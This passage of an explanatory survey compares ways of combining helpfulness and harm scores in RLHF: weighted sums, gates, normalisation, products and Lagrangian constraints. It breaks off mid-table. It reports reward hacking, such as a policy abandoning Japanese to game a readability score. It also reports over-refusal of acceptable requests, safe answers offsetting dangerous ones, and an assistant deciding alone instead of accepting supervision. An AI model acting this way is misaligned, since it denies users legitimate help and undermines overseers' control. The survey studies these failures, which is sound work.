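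Benavoli and colleagues also argue that forced choices could make an AI system less likely to accept supervision. In their model, an assistant learns a person's utilities from their choices, and can then act, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person decide. Letting the person decide is never worse if the person never errs, but if the person sometimes errs and the assistant is certain of what they want, it gets better results by deciding alone. Forced choices between incomparable options look like errors, so they push the assistant towards deciding alone. They prove that the problem goes away if the person is rational and can leave options unranked.

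The result depends on the assistant being certain of the person's utilities. An unsure assistant may still have good reason to ask. But an ordinary reward model has no measure of uncertainty, and the paper warns against this kind of design.

### What separate labels preserve

When annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the dataset records that response A is more helpful and response B is less harmful. If they judged only which response was better overall, the dataset would record an essentially random choice between the two.

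People may still be able to rank a pair of responses when its helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict. Most people would easily prefer a slightly less helpful answer to a far more dangerous one. Separate labels therefore mark too many pairs as hard, and they don't show how far apart the responses are in either respect. But they do let a developer find and inspect the conflicting pairs, which isn't possible when each pair has only a single label.

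Each of the two rankings is still a forced choice, and each criterion can contain conflicts of its own. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. An annotator who cares about all three may be unable to say which of two responses is more helpful. Annotators may also be unable to rank two responses on harmlessness if one reveals a stranger's address and the other gives bad medical advice. Asking annotators the same question again would not expose every such problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently.

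### Letting annotators choose both

One remedy is to let people select more than one response. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) describes a shopper who looks at several laptops and sets aside those they would not buy. Rejecting a laptop means at least one of the others is better, and the shopper doesn't have to say which. In the locked-house example, an annotator could keep A, B and C (the refusal), and reject the fourth response, which had a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.

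A person who keeps two options may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. The 2023 model assumes they can't compare them. It gives each option several hidden utilities and assumes that people keep every option that no other option dominates. It estimates the utilities from people's choices and sets the number of utilities by cross-validation (checking predictions on held-out choices).

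Benavoli and colleagues show how this works on simulated data, using an invented person with two utilities over a range of options. Offered one option with utilities (9.47, 3.05) and another with (7.25, 1.79), the person keeps only the first, which is better on both. Offered the first and a third with (9.1, 8.88), the person keeps both, since each is better on one utility. From 100 such choices among 60 options, the method recovered the shape of both utilities.

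Several utilities can't explain every pattern of choices. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which they can explain which options someone keeps. One condition, named after the statistician Herman Chernoff, is that an option kept from a large set must also be kept from any smaller set that contains it. Real choices may break such rules. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choices under uncertainty, found signs of both incomplete and intransitive preferences in the same data, a combination that its standard models don't allow.

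The choices reveal only the order in which each utility ranks the responses, so they show where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict but not how to trade one against the other. They also don't reveal which utility is helpfulness and which is harmlessness. Asking about each goal separately solves this second problem, because the developer knows which goal each answer is about.

The method also assumes that no two options are exactly equal. If an annotator keeps two equally good pancake recipes, the model has to treat the pair as a conflict. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas make the opposite mistake by treating every "no preference" as near-equality.

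Laboratory evidence suggests that the assumption is a real problem. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) showed 138 people 50 menus of consumer goods and let them choose several items from each. Most people chose approximately as if they were maximising a single utility function, and they showed at least one genuine indifference, typically more than three. So when people choose both of two ordinary goods, they often seem to consider them equally good.

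Economists have tried to observe incomparability more directly. According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Deparis and colleagues (2012) studied people who could declare two options incomparable. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) proposed counting options as incomparable if someone would pay a small amount to postpone the decision. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, so this test distinguishes incomparability from a tie, but not from uncertainty, because someone who expects to learn more would also pay.

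### A "cannot compare" button, and whether people could use it

The most direct remedy is to offer annotators separate answers for "equally good" and "cannot compare". No published experiment appears to have done this with people judging language model responses. MultiPref allowed annotators to call a pair tied, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offered "about the same", but neither had a separate answer for pairs that annotators could not rank.

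Wang doubts that such a button would work. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily between incomparable cities, or may have found the choice hard and then talked themselves into a preference. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases. The button would help only if people could reliably tell incomparability from indifference and uncertainty, and Wang argues that this takes careful conceptual training. A developer could train a small group of experts, but they would not be representative of the public, and their judgments would have less democratic legitimacy.

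Wang offers no supporting experiment, and the objection is stronger against the word "incommensurable" than against the idea. Annotators don't need to know the word to compare A with B and then A+ with B. A developer could run this small-improvement test on a sample of pairs and use the answers to classify them afterward. That would separate ties from the other causes, but not incomparability from uncertainty. It would also require more annotation and improvements that are small but noticeable.

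Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should change what they train for because some options are incomparable. They argue that people have *preferential gaps*, pairs of options that a person neither ranks nor considers equal, and cite economic experiments as evidence. One example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They suggest replacing the single reward with a representation such as a vector of rewards or a range of values for each option, so that a system could tell the user that a choice is hard.

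Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward for tasks where people are usually willing to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing mathematics homework. Separate reward models, weighted differently in different contexts, cover more situations, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this approach as several narrow solutions joined together. They would align a general-purpose assistant with standards for what a good assistant should do, agreed by the people it affects, rather than with the user's preferences.

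Wang replies that preference data will remain important because there is so much of it, and that relying on other sources gives experts more influence. The proposed standards can also conflict. A good assistant should help a user who is locked out but not a burglar. Even if a written standard includes both rules, someone still has to decide how much detail to give when the assistant can't tell which of them is asking.

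## Fixed formulas: weighted sums, thresholds and products

The most direct way to settle how much safety is worth is to write the answer into a formula before training starts.

### The weighted sum

The usual choice is a weighted sum of the reward *r* and the cost *c*, with a trade-off weight *v*:

$$S = r - v\,c$$

In the locked-house example, the full instructions (A) get 4 − 3*v*, the careful partial answer (B) gets 2 + *v*, and the refusal (C) gets 2*v*. A scores highest when *v* is below 0.5, B when it is between 0.5 and 2, and C when it is above 2.

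These boundaries depend on the units of the two scores, which reflect how consistent the annotators are and not a deliberate choice. Suppose clearer instructions make the harmlessness annotators more consistent, and every cost doubles, to 6, −2 and −4. Nobody's values have changed, but the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 1. A weight of 0.4 now selects the careful answer instead of the dangerous instructions, and a weight of 1.5 now selects the refusal instead of the careful answer. A developer who retrains either model may therefore have to choose *v* again.

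The mismatch can be worse when the scores come from different kinds of model. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a paper on image generation, combines a Bradley–Terry preference score with a checklist whose items are scored zero or one, and describes the relative weight of the two as extremely hard to tune.

A weighted sum also lets enough helpfulness outweigh any amount of harm. With *v* at 1, A wins once its reward exceeds 6, even though it is as dangerous as before. Some options on the Pareto front also cannot win at any weight.

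### Fitting the weights to ranked examples

A developer can decide which responses should score highest and then find weights that produce that ranking, rather than guessing the weights. OpenAI did this in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). They started with an ordinary reward model for helpfulness and added points for following a written safety policy.

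"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" breaks a safety policy into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental towards the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is the helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of these probabilities and of a few broader grades built from them, such as "ideal".

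To fit the weights, the team generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request the model should refuse, these were a good refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden content. The loss for each pair, where *a* should rank above *b*, is:

$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_b - R_a)$$

The loss is zero once the better response scores at least one point higher than the other. Because *R* includes the helpfulness score, the fitted weights adapt to the scale of whichever reward model the developer uses. Fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labeled only 518 responses, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions.

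Researchers on the team then judged the finished models without knowing which was which:

| Training data or reward | Responses without forbidden content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness plus human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The human comparisons caused a worse problem at first, as the policy trained on them refused every acceptable request in the test set. Only a third of the acceptable prompts came with a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety comparisons made up 1% of the reward model's data. The team added more refusals marked as bad before running the comparison in the table. A rule against refusing acceptable requests avoids this problem because it penalises every such refusal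 the policy writes.

The team also tried setting the weights by hand, on a smaller model. With fitted weights, 94.5% of responses were safe and the model answered 93.7% of acceptable requests. Hand-set weights gave 96.2% and 90.3%, and multiplying the hand-set weights by ten gave 98.6% and 87.7%. (Judging by the paper's text, the appendix table appears to swap these two column headings.) The fitted weights were thus one point on this trade-off, determined by rankings that OpenAI had written. The method suits policies that developers can break into checkable statements, and Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to use for something like essay quality.

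### Normalising each score

Another remedy is to put both scores on a common scale. This matters particularly in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the policy writes several responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability.

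Developers using several rewards have often added them up and then normalised the total to get the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed in *MO-GRPO* that the reward that varies most then dominates the advantage. In a large group with uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on training.

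In their translation experiment, they trained small models to turn English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more than the accuracy reward. A version of Llama trained with ordinary GRPO stopped writing Japanese, which let it avoid difficult Japanese words. In one example it paraphrased the English and received a readability score of 0.99.

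MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which brings both correlations in the example above to 0.71. Rescaling a reward, such as by doubling every cost in the locked-house example, then has no effect. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the Llama model trained this way beat its starting point 68.8% of the time on Japanese, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO.

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) arrived at nearly the same method in *GDPO*, for a different reason. Suppose a group has two responses and there are two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward, ordinary GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately gives 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. GDPO then normalises the totals across the whole training batch to keep their size stable. It usually did better than GRPO on tool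 use, mathematics and programming, but Liu and colleagues did not test it on helpfulness and harmlessness. *GD²PO* (2026), which builds on GDPO, was tested on these. On both base models, its best version had a higher overall average than the methods it was compared with.

Normalisation replaces the annotators' units with units that depend on what the policy writes. In a group containing A, B and C, the standard deviations are 1.63 for reward and 2.16 for cost, so weighting the normalised scores equally is the same as setting *v* to 0.76, and B wins. If the policy then learns to stop writing A, the group contains only B and C. Their rewards differ by 2 and their costs by 1, so equal weights are now the same as setting *v* to 2, and the two responses tie. A slightly higher weight on harmlessness would make C, the refusal, win, though the same weight would have selected B when the group included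 A. As a policy becomes safer and its costs become more similar, normalising within groups can magnify the small differences that remain.

*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a version that should avoid this drift. It estimates each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before reinforcement learning, and uses those numbers throughout. The effective trade-off weight then stays the same, but the developer still has to choose it.

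Some evidence also suggests that equal influence is the wrong goal when one reward matters most. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four attempts to use GDPO with several rewards, none of which beat a baseline that counted the secondary rewards only for correct answers. The paper's explanation is that normalising every reward diluted the signal for correctness. One of the four runs ran out of memory and another was unstable, so this is weak evidence against GDPO. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a small model trained with separate normalisation held its peak accuracy, while one trained on a sum of the raw rewards peaked early and then declined.

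At least one developer has used GDPO in a full training run of a language model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using it to combine the reward for each task with a reward for correct formatting. The balance between helpfulness and safety seems to have depended more on the mixture of prompts than on GDPO. The developer added safety prompts in later stages and changed the mixture between stages to target the model's weakest behaviours.

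### Weights that barely matter, and gates

Even with normalised scores, changing the trade-off weight may do little if one goal is much easier than the other. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was easy. In a similar run, a smaller model learned to do it within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

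A gate, which gave credit for a short answer only if the answer was also correct, worked better. On problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the gate in place, changing the weight also had more predictable effects. Refusing is a similarly easy way to be harmless, so small changes to *v* might do little to prevent refusals, though this is an extrapolation from mathematics.

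Meta used a kind of gate for Llama 2. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, with scores between 0 and 1, and switched between them:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta then converted the result to an unbounded scale and normalised it to balance it against the KL penalty. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored below it.

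For the locked house, the logistic function turns the costs into safety scores of 0.05 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.88 for C. The winner then depends on whether Meta had tagged the prompt as risky, so the tag acts as a trade-off weight. If it had, only the safety scores would count, and C, the refusal, would win. If not, A would get 0.05, B and C would get their helpfulness scores, and B would win.

The threshold has two odd effects on untagged prompts. A response with a cost of 1.7 is clearly unsafe, but its safety score is just above 0.15, so it gets full credit for helpfulness and no penalty. An unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 also ranks above a safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.10, because the formula puts both scores on the same scale even though they measure different things.

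DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went further and used only the tag. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs that another DeepSeek model had judged, and a safety model trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe. Every general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and its responses get only that dataset's reward, so no formula weighs a response's helpfulness against its harm. If the locked-house question were in the helpfulness dataset, the full instructions would score higher, and if it were in the safety dataset, the refusal would. This method depends on sorting prompts well, which is hardest for ambiguous ones like this.

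The safety model scores the whole response, including the reasoning before the final answer, while the helpfulness model scores only the final answer. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage, because it found that longer training on them could lead the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Bending the scores before adding them

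A sum lets a very good score make up for a very bad one because each extra point is worth as much as the last. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, change this by transforming each score before adding:

$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}) + \log \sigma(h - h_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *h* is a harmlessness score, such as minus the cost, and the two reference values are the scores of responses that are just good enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(*r* − *r*_ref) is the probability that an annotator would find the response more helpful than the reference. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the probability that it passes both comparisons is the product of the two probabilities. Since *u* is the logarithm of this product, maximising *u* maximises the probability that the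 response is both helpful and harmless.

Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 90% chance of passing each of two tests with one that has a 45% chance on one test and 99% on the other. The raw scores add up to the same total for both responses, but the chances of passing both tests are 81% and 45%, so the transformed sum is clearly higher for the balanced response.

The reference values set the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, as the weight does in a weighted sum. In the locked-house example, suppose the harmlessness reference is the line between safe and unsafe, and the helpfulness reference is 2, the score of the careful answer, B. The chance of passing both tests is then 4% for A, 37% for B and 10% for C. If the helpfulness reference drops to −2, nearly every answer counts as helpful enough, and C, the refusal, narrowly beats B, 78% to 72%.

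To test the method, the team trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had released. A response counted as a success if a separate, larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum beat the best of nine weighted sums, both in reinforcement learning and when the team picked the best of up to 191 responses. In reinforcement learning, the gap was widest when the policy had moved far from the starting model, where the policy trained on the weighted sum began to exploit its reward models. The team used only prompts from the helpfulness data for reinforcement learning, so this is a limited test of how the formula handles dangerous requests.

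In a test on helpfulness alone, the logarithm did not help without a reference score for each prompt. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt. This doesn't matter for a plain sum, but it does for a curve, which flattens out at a particular score.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, nevertheless use one threshold for all prompts. They borrow from economics the idea that a good is worth most to people who have little of it. Their best version leaves helpfulness alone and transforms harmlessness:

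$$T(h) = \begin{cases} \ln(h + 1) & \text{if } h > 0 \\ 2h & \text{if } h \le 0 \end{cases}$$

This doubles the penalty for negative scores and gives less and less credit for extra safety above zero. The totals for A, B and C change from 1, 3 and 2 with a plain sum to −2, 2.7 and 1.1, so both the dangerous instructions and the refusal fall further behind the careful answer.

In tests on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, an automatic judge preferred the new version to one trained on a plain sum in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. These figures leave out ties, which made up more than half of the harmlessness comparisons. The steeper penalty mattered most. Without it, the win rate on helpfulness fell to 7% because the model dodged questions. Without the logarithm, the win rates were 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness, which is arguably just as good.

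The results were also sensitive to the settings. When the team transformed helpfulness instead, moving the threshold from −3 to 0 lowered the harmlessness win rate from 67% to 28% and raised the helpfulness win rate from 41% to 61%, for one choice of the other settings. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider a single threshold more principled and scalable than one that varies by prompt. Their argument would be convincing for a cost model whose zero comes from safety labels, but they trained both reward models only on comparisons.

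### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a product to train GPT-5, released in 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward for safety-related prompts as

$$R = h \times s$$

where *h* is now helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A clear or severe violation of OpenAI's policy gets a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. Minor violations get a score in between.

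OpenAI had previously trained models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Its model o3 gave full details for igniting a firework compound when the question looked technical, but refused when asked more bluntly for the same information. The new reward is based on the response instead, and also counts indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative.

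Suppose the three locked-house responses have helpfulness scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.1, and safety scores of 0.05, 0.73 and 0.88 as before. The products are 0.05, 0.44 and 0.09, so B scores highest by a wide margin. If the refusal also gave a reason and suggested a locksmith, its helpfulness score might rise to 0.5, which would bring its product level with B's.

Ranking responses by a product makes the order depend on each scale's zero point but not on its units, the reverse of a weighted sum. Doubling every helpfulness score doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. But if the helpfulness scale ran from 0.5 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the products would be 0.05, 0.58 and 0.48, and the plain refusal would come much closer to ranking first. Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores are therefore unsuitable for multiplying, because they have no fixed zero and can be negative.

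A product also works as a soft gate. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies a reward for quality by one for brevity, and shows that this is equivalent to a hard gate when the quality reward is either 0 or 1. When a reward model supplied graded scores instead, hard gates performed worse than multiplication and made responses too short.

Yuan and colleagues compared the new training with refusal training in two ways. One was a controlled experiment with two otherwise matched models, and the other compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, which differ in many respects. Outside reviewers judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy:

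| Comparison | Share rated safe: new / refusal-trained | More helpful: new / refusal-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | 90% / 87% | 53% / 30% |
| GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | 90% / 85% | 56% / 32% |

The remaining failures were also milder. On prompts related to biological weapons, OpenAI's automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled experiment, though, safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests for illicit help. That experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores either, because the new method also changed the example responses that the model imitated before reinforcement learning.

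Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to be as helpful as possible within the limits of the safety policy. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores enforces those limits only for the worst violations. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 gets the same reward as a perfectly safe one that is half as helpful, so the model can still increase its reward by committing a minor violation to give a more helpful answer.

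## A constraint on harm: the Lagrangian method

All of these formulas fix the relative weight of helpfulness and harm in advance. A developer can instead set a limit on harm and let training find the weight that meets it. Safe RLHF works this way, using the separate reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues built for it.

### From a limit to a multiplier

Dai and colleagues first wrote the problem in a strict form, in which every response to every prompt must have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. They therefore limited the average cost instead:

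$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

The averages run over the training prompts and the policy's own responses to them, and τ is the limit. The formula omits the usual KL penalty.

The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without a constraint by adding a multiplier λ, which is zero or more:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau)$$

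We can see why this works by treating it as a game in which one player picks the policy to make *L* large, and a second player then picks λ to make it small. If the average cost is above the limit, the second player can make *L* as low as they like by raising λ. If the average cost is below the limit, their best choice is λ = 0, which leaves only the reward. The first player should therefore pick the most helpful policy that respects the limit, which solves the original problem.

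Training is easier in the reverse order, with λ chosen first and the policy then optimised for it. With λ fixed, λτ is a constant, so training only has to maximise the average of *r* − λ*c*, which is the weighted sum again with λ as the trade-off weight. Reversing the order gives the same answer if the developer can choose any mixture of responses and at least one policy has an average cost strictly below the limit. The second requirement is called Slater's condition, and a policy that refuses everything will usually satisfy it. The first requirement holds only approximately, because a neural network can't represent every possible policy.

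Safe RLHF alternates between two updates. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards responses with a higher *r* − λ*c*. The multiplier then changes according to a moving average of recent costs, with a step size η:

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \eta\, \lambda\, (\text{average cost} - \tau)$$

The multiplier λ rises while the policy's average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. The step size η was 0.01 in the first round of training, so with λ at 1, an average cost 2 points over the limit raises λ by about 2%. Dai and colleagues also divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't make the policy's updates larger.

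### The locked house with a limit of zero

Suppose the limit is zero and the locked-house question is the only prompt. A policy that always gives the careful partial answer (B) has an average reward of 2 and an average cost of −1. Because this cost is one point below the limit, the policy can sometimes give the full instructions (A) instead. If it gives A with probability *p* and B otherwise, its average cost is 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1, which reaches zero when *p* is a quarter. The average reward is then 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5, the highest possible within the limit. Mixing A with the refusal (C), for example, allows A 40% of the time but gives an average reward of only 1.6.

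The multiplier for this policy is 0.5. At that value, A and B both score 2.5 and C scores 1, so giving A more often and B less often, or the reverse, doesn't change the policy's average score. With a smaller multiplier the policy would always give A and break the limit, while with a slightly larger one it would always give B and stay below the limit.

The multiplier, which economists call a shadow price, is also the rate at which the average reward rises as the limit is loosened. Raising the limit from 0 to 0.1 lets the policy give A 27.5% of the time, which raises the average reward by 0.05, the multiplier of 0.5 times the increase of 0.1.

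Without a KL penalty, the alternating updates never converge to this mixture. In a simpler version of the update, λ itself changes in proportion to the excess cost. It falls by one unit each time the policy gives B and rises by three each time the policy gives A, so it hovers around 0.5. Averaged over training, the policy gives A a quarter of the time, but at any one moment it gives only A or only B.

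A KL penalty removes this problem because it makes the policy change gradually as λ changes. With β at 1 and a starting model that gives the three responses equal probability, the average cost is zero when λ is about 0.67. The policy then gives A 29% of the time, B 56% and C 15%. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy's average cost never increases as λ rises, so a simple search can find the right value.

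A developer who already knew that value could use 0.67 as a fixed trade-off weight and get the same policy, so the constraint is a way of choosing the weight. Its advantage over a fixed weight is that the limit can stay the same when the cost model's units change. If every cost doubles, the multiplier halves and the policy stays the same. The limit does depend on where zero falls on the cost scale, which is why Dai and colleagues used safety labels to set the zero point.

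### Three rounds from Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and trained the policy further in each of three rounds of data collection. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest policy and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses. The limit on average cost was 0, the line between safe and unsafe, in the first round and −3 in the other two, which left a margin of safety.

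On the team's evaluation prompts, people flagged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses as harmful, but only 2.45% of the third-round model's. In human comparisons, the third-round model's Elo score was 363.86 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 237.98 points higher for harmlessness. Elo scores are Bradley–Terry scores in different units, so these gains mean the model would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 points for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

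These figures don't isolate the effect of the constraint, because each round also added new prompts and labels. For a more direct test, the team trained policies with seven fixed trade-off weights (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) and had GPT-4 compare each with Alpaca. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness for harmlessness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but the improvements were still smaller than with Safe RLHF.

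The constraint did better than the theory predicts, since the right fixed weight should do equally well. The right weight may have been between the values tested, for example at 0.7 or 1.5. Or a changing weight may help training by being high while the policy is unsafe and low afterwards. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The constraint also didn't remove the need for tuning, since the team changed the limit, the step size and the starting multiplier between rounds.

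Safe RLHF dates from October 2023 and notes that its models predate Llama 2. Most later experiments on this method use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so its effect on a much more capable assistant is an open question. The paper also covers only conversations with one prompt and one response. A burglar could ask about the lock, the alarm and the neighbours' habits in separate messages, and each reply might have a low cost on its own.

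### When safe answers pay for dangerous ones

The best policy in the locked-house example gives full break-in instructions a quarter of the time. It stays within the limit because three careful answers, each with a cost of −1, offset one dangerous answer with a cost of 3. Safe answers to other prompts can also offset dangerous ones, so how much harm the limit allows depends on how many easy prompts are in the training set. A policy can even offset a dangerous answer by making a safe one more obviously safe, since the cost largely measures the cost model's confidence that a response is unsafe.

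Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They took a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training it further with a limit on average cost didn't make it safer.

Their solution, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging. The costs of A, B and C become 3, 0 and 0, so the average can be zero only if the policy never gives A. The best policy then always gives B, for a reward of 2 instead of 2.5. Any multiplier above 2/3 produces this policy, so the exact value matters less, and RePO raises the multiplier whenever unsafe responses occur, up to a cap. The refusal's lower original cost also no longer counts, so even a very large multiplier can't make it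 score higher than B.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models:

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
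| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

"Untrained" here means before safety training. The fifth row shows safety compensation clearly. The average cost was almost 7 points below zero, yet the cost model rated 23% of the responses unsafe.

GPT-4's ratings are better evidence for RePO than the cost model's, because RePO was trained with that same cost model. The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because GPT-4 rated a largely different set of prompts. RePO improved safety without reducing helpfulness, as average reward rose slightly on both models, whereas it fell under Safe RLHF. But GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe. Training aims to meet the strict constraint, but neither the cost model nor the trained policy is good enough to guarantee it.

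### Uncertain averages and bad tails

A developer who is content to limit the average cost can still only estimate it from a sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces HC-RLHF, which tests the policy before release. The method sets aside some prompts, trains the policy on the rest, and then uses the reserved prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the policy's average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

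Suppose the limit is 0, and the policy's responses in the test have an average cost of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 6. With 4,000 responses, the 90% upper bound is about −0.08 and the policy passes. With 400, the bound is about 0.19 and it fails. To make a pass more likely, HC-RLHF also adds a safety margin to the average cost during training. The margin is larger than the final test requires, because training checks the constraint many times and the policy could satisfy it by chance.

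The team proved that the chance of returning a policy over the limit is at most a level the developer chooses. They set this level at 10%, and none of their 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model returned a policy over the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would occur only about 4% of the time. In a separate test with Llama 3.2 3B, they tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 also preferred HC-RLHF's responses to Safe RLHF's on helpfulness (55% to 30%, with the rest tied) and on harmlessness (46% to 29%), though on only 100 prompts.

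The guarantee still covers only the average cost, so a policy can pass while giving some very dangerous answers. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, but people trying to misuse the model will send different ones. This team trained its cost model only on comparisons, without safety labels, so a guarantee that the average cost is below zero has no clear meaning.

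A later method from an overlapping team, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses the whole range of costs (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*). Suppose we sort 100 responses from the trained policy and 100 from the starting model by cost, then compare the two lists rank by rank. If the policy's cost is no higher at any rank, its costs are *stochastically smaller*. Under this test, many very safe responses can't make up for a few terrible ones. Two models can't be ordered this way if each has lower costs at some ranks.

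RAD's training constraint is weaker than this definition. It averages the policy's improvements over the starting model, counting any rank where the policy is worse as zero, and requires the result to be at least 10. A policy that improved by 20 points on the safer half of its responses and got 5 points worse on the riskier half would still pass. The team acknowledges that its guarantee holds only if no rank gets worse, and reports that these declines typically shrink towards zero during training.

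Developers can also give some ranks more weight than others. Equal weights bring the method close to a constraint on the average cost, while putting all the weight on the highest costs targets the worst responses. The team tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, with three training runs each. The table shows four of them. The last column gives GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on which response was less harmful for prompts from HarmBench, a set designed to provoke harmful answers.

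| Training | Safe responses, according to the cost model | HarmBench: wins / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
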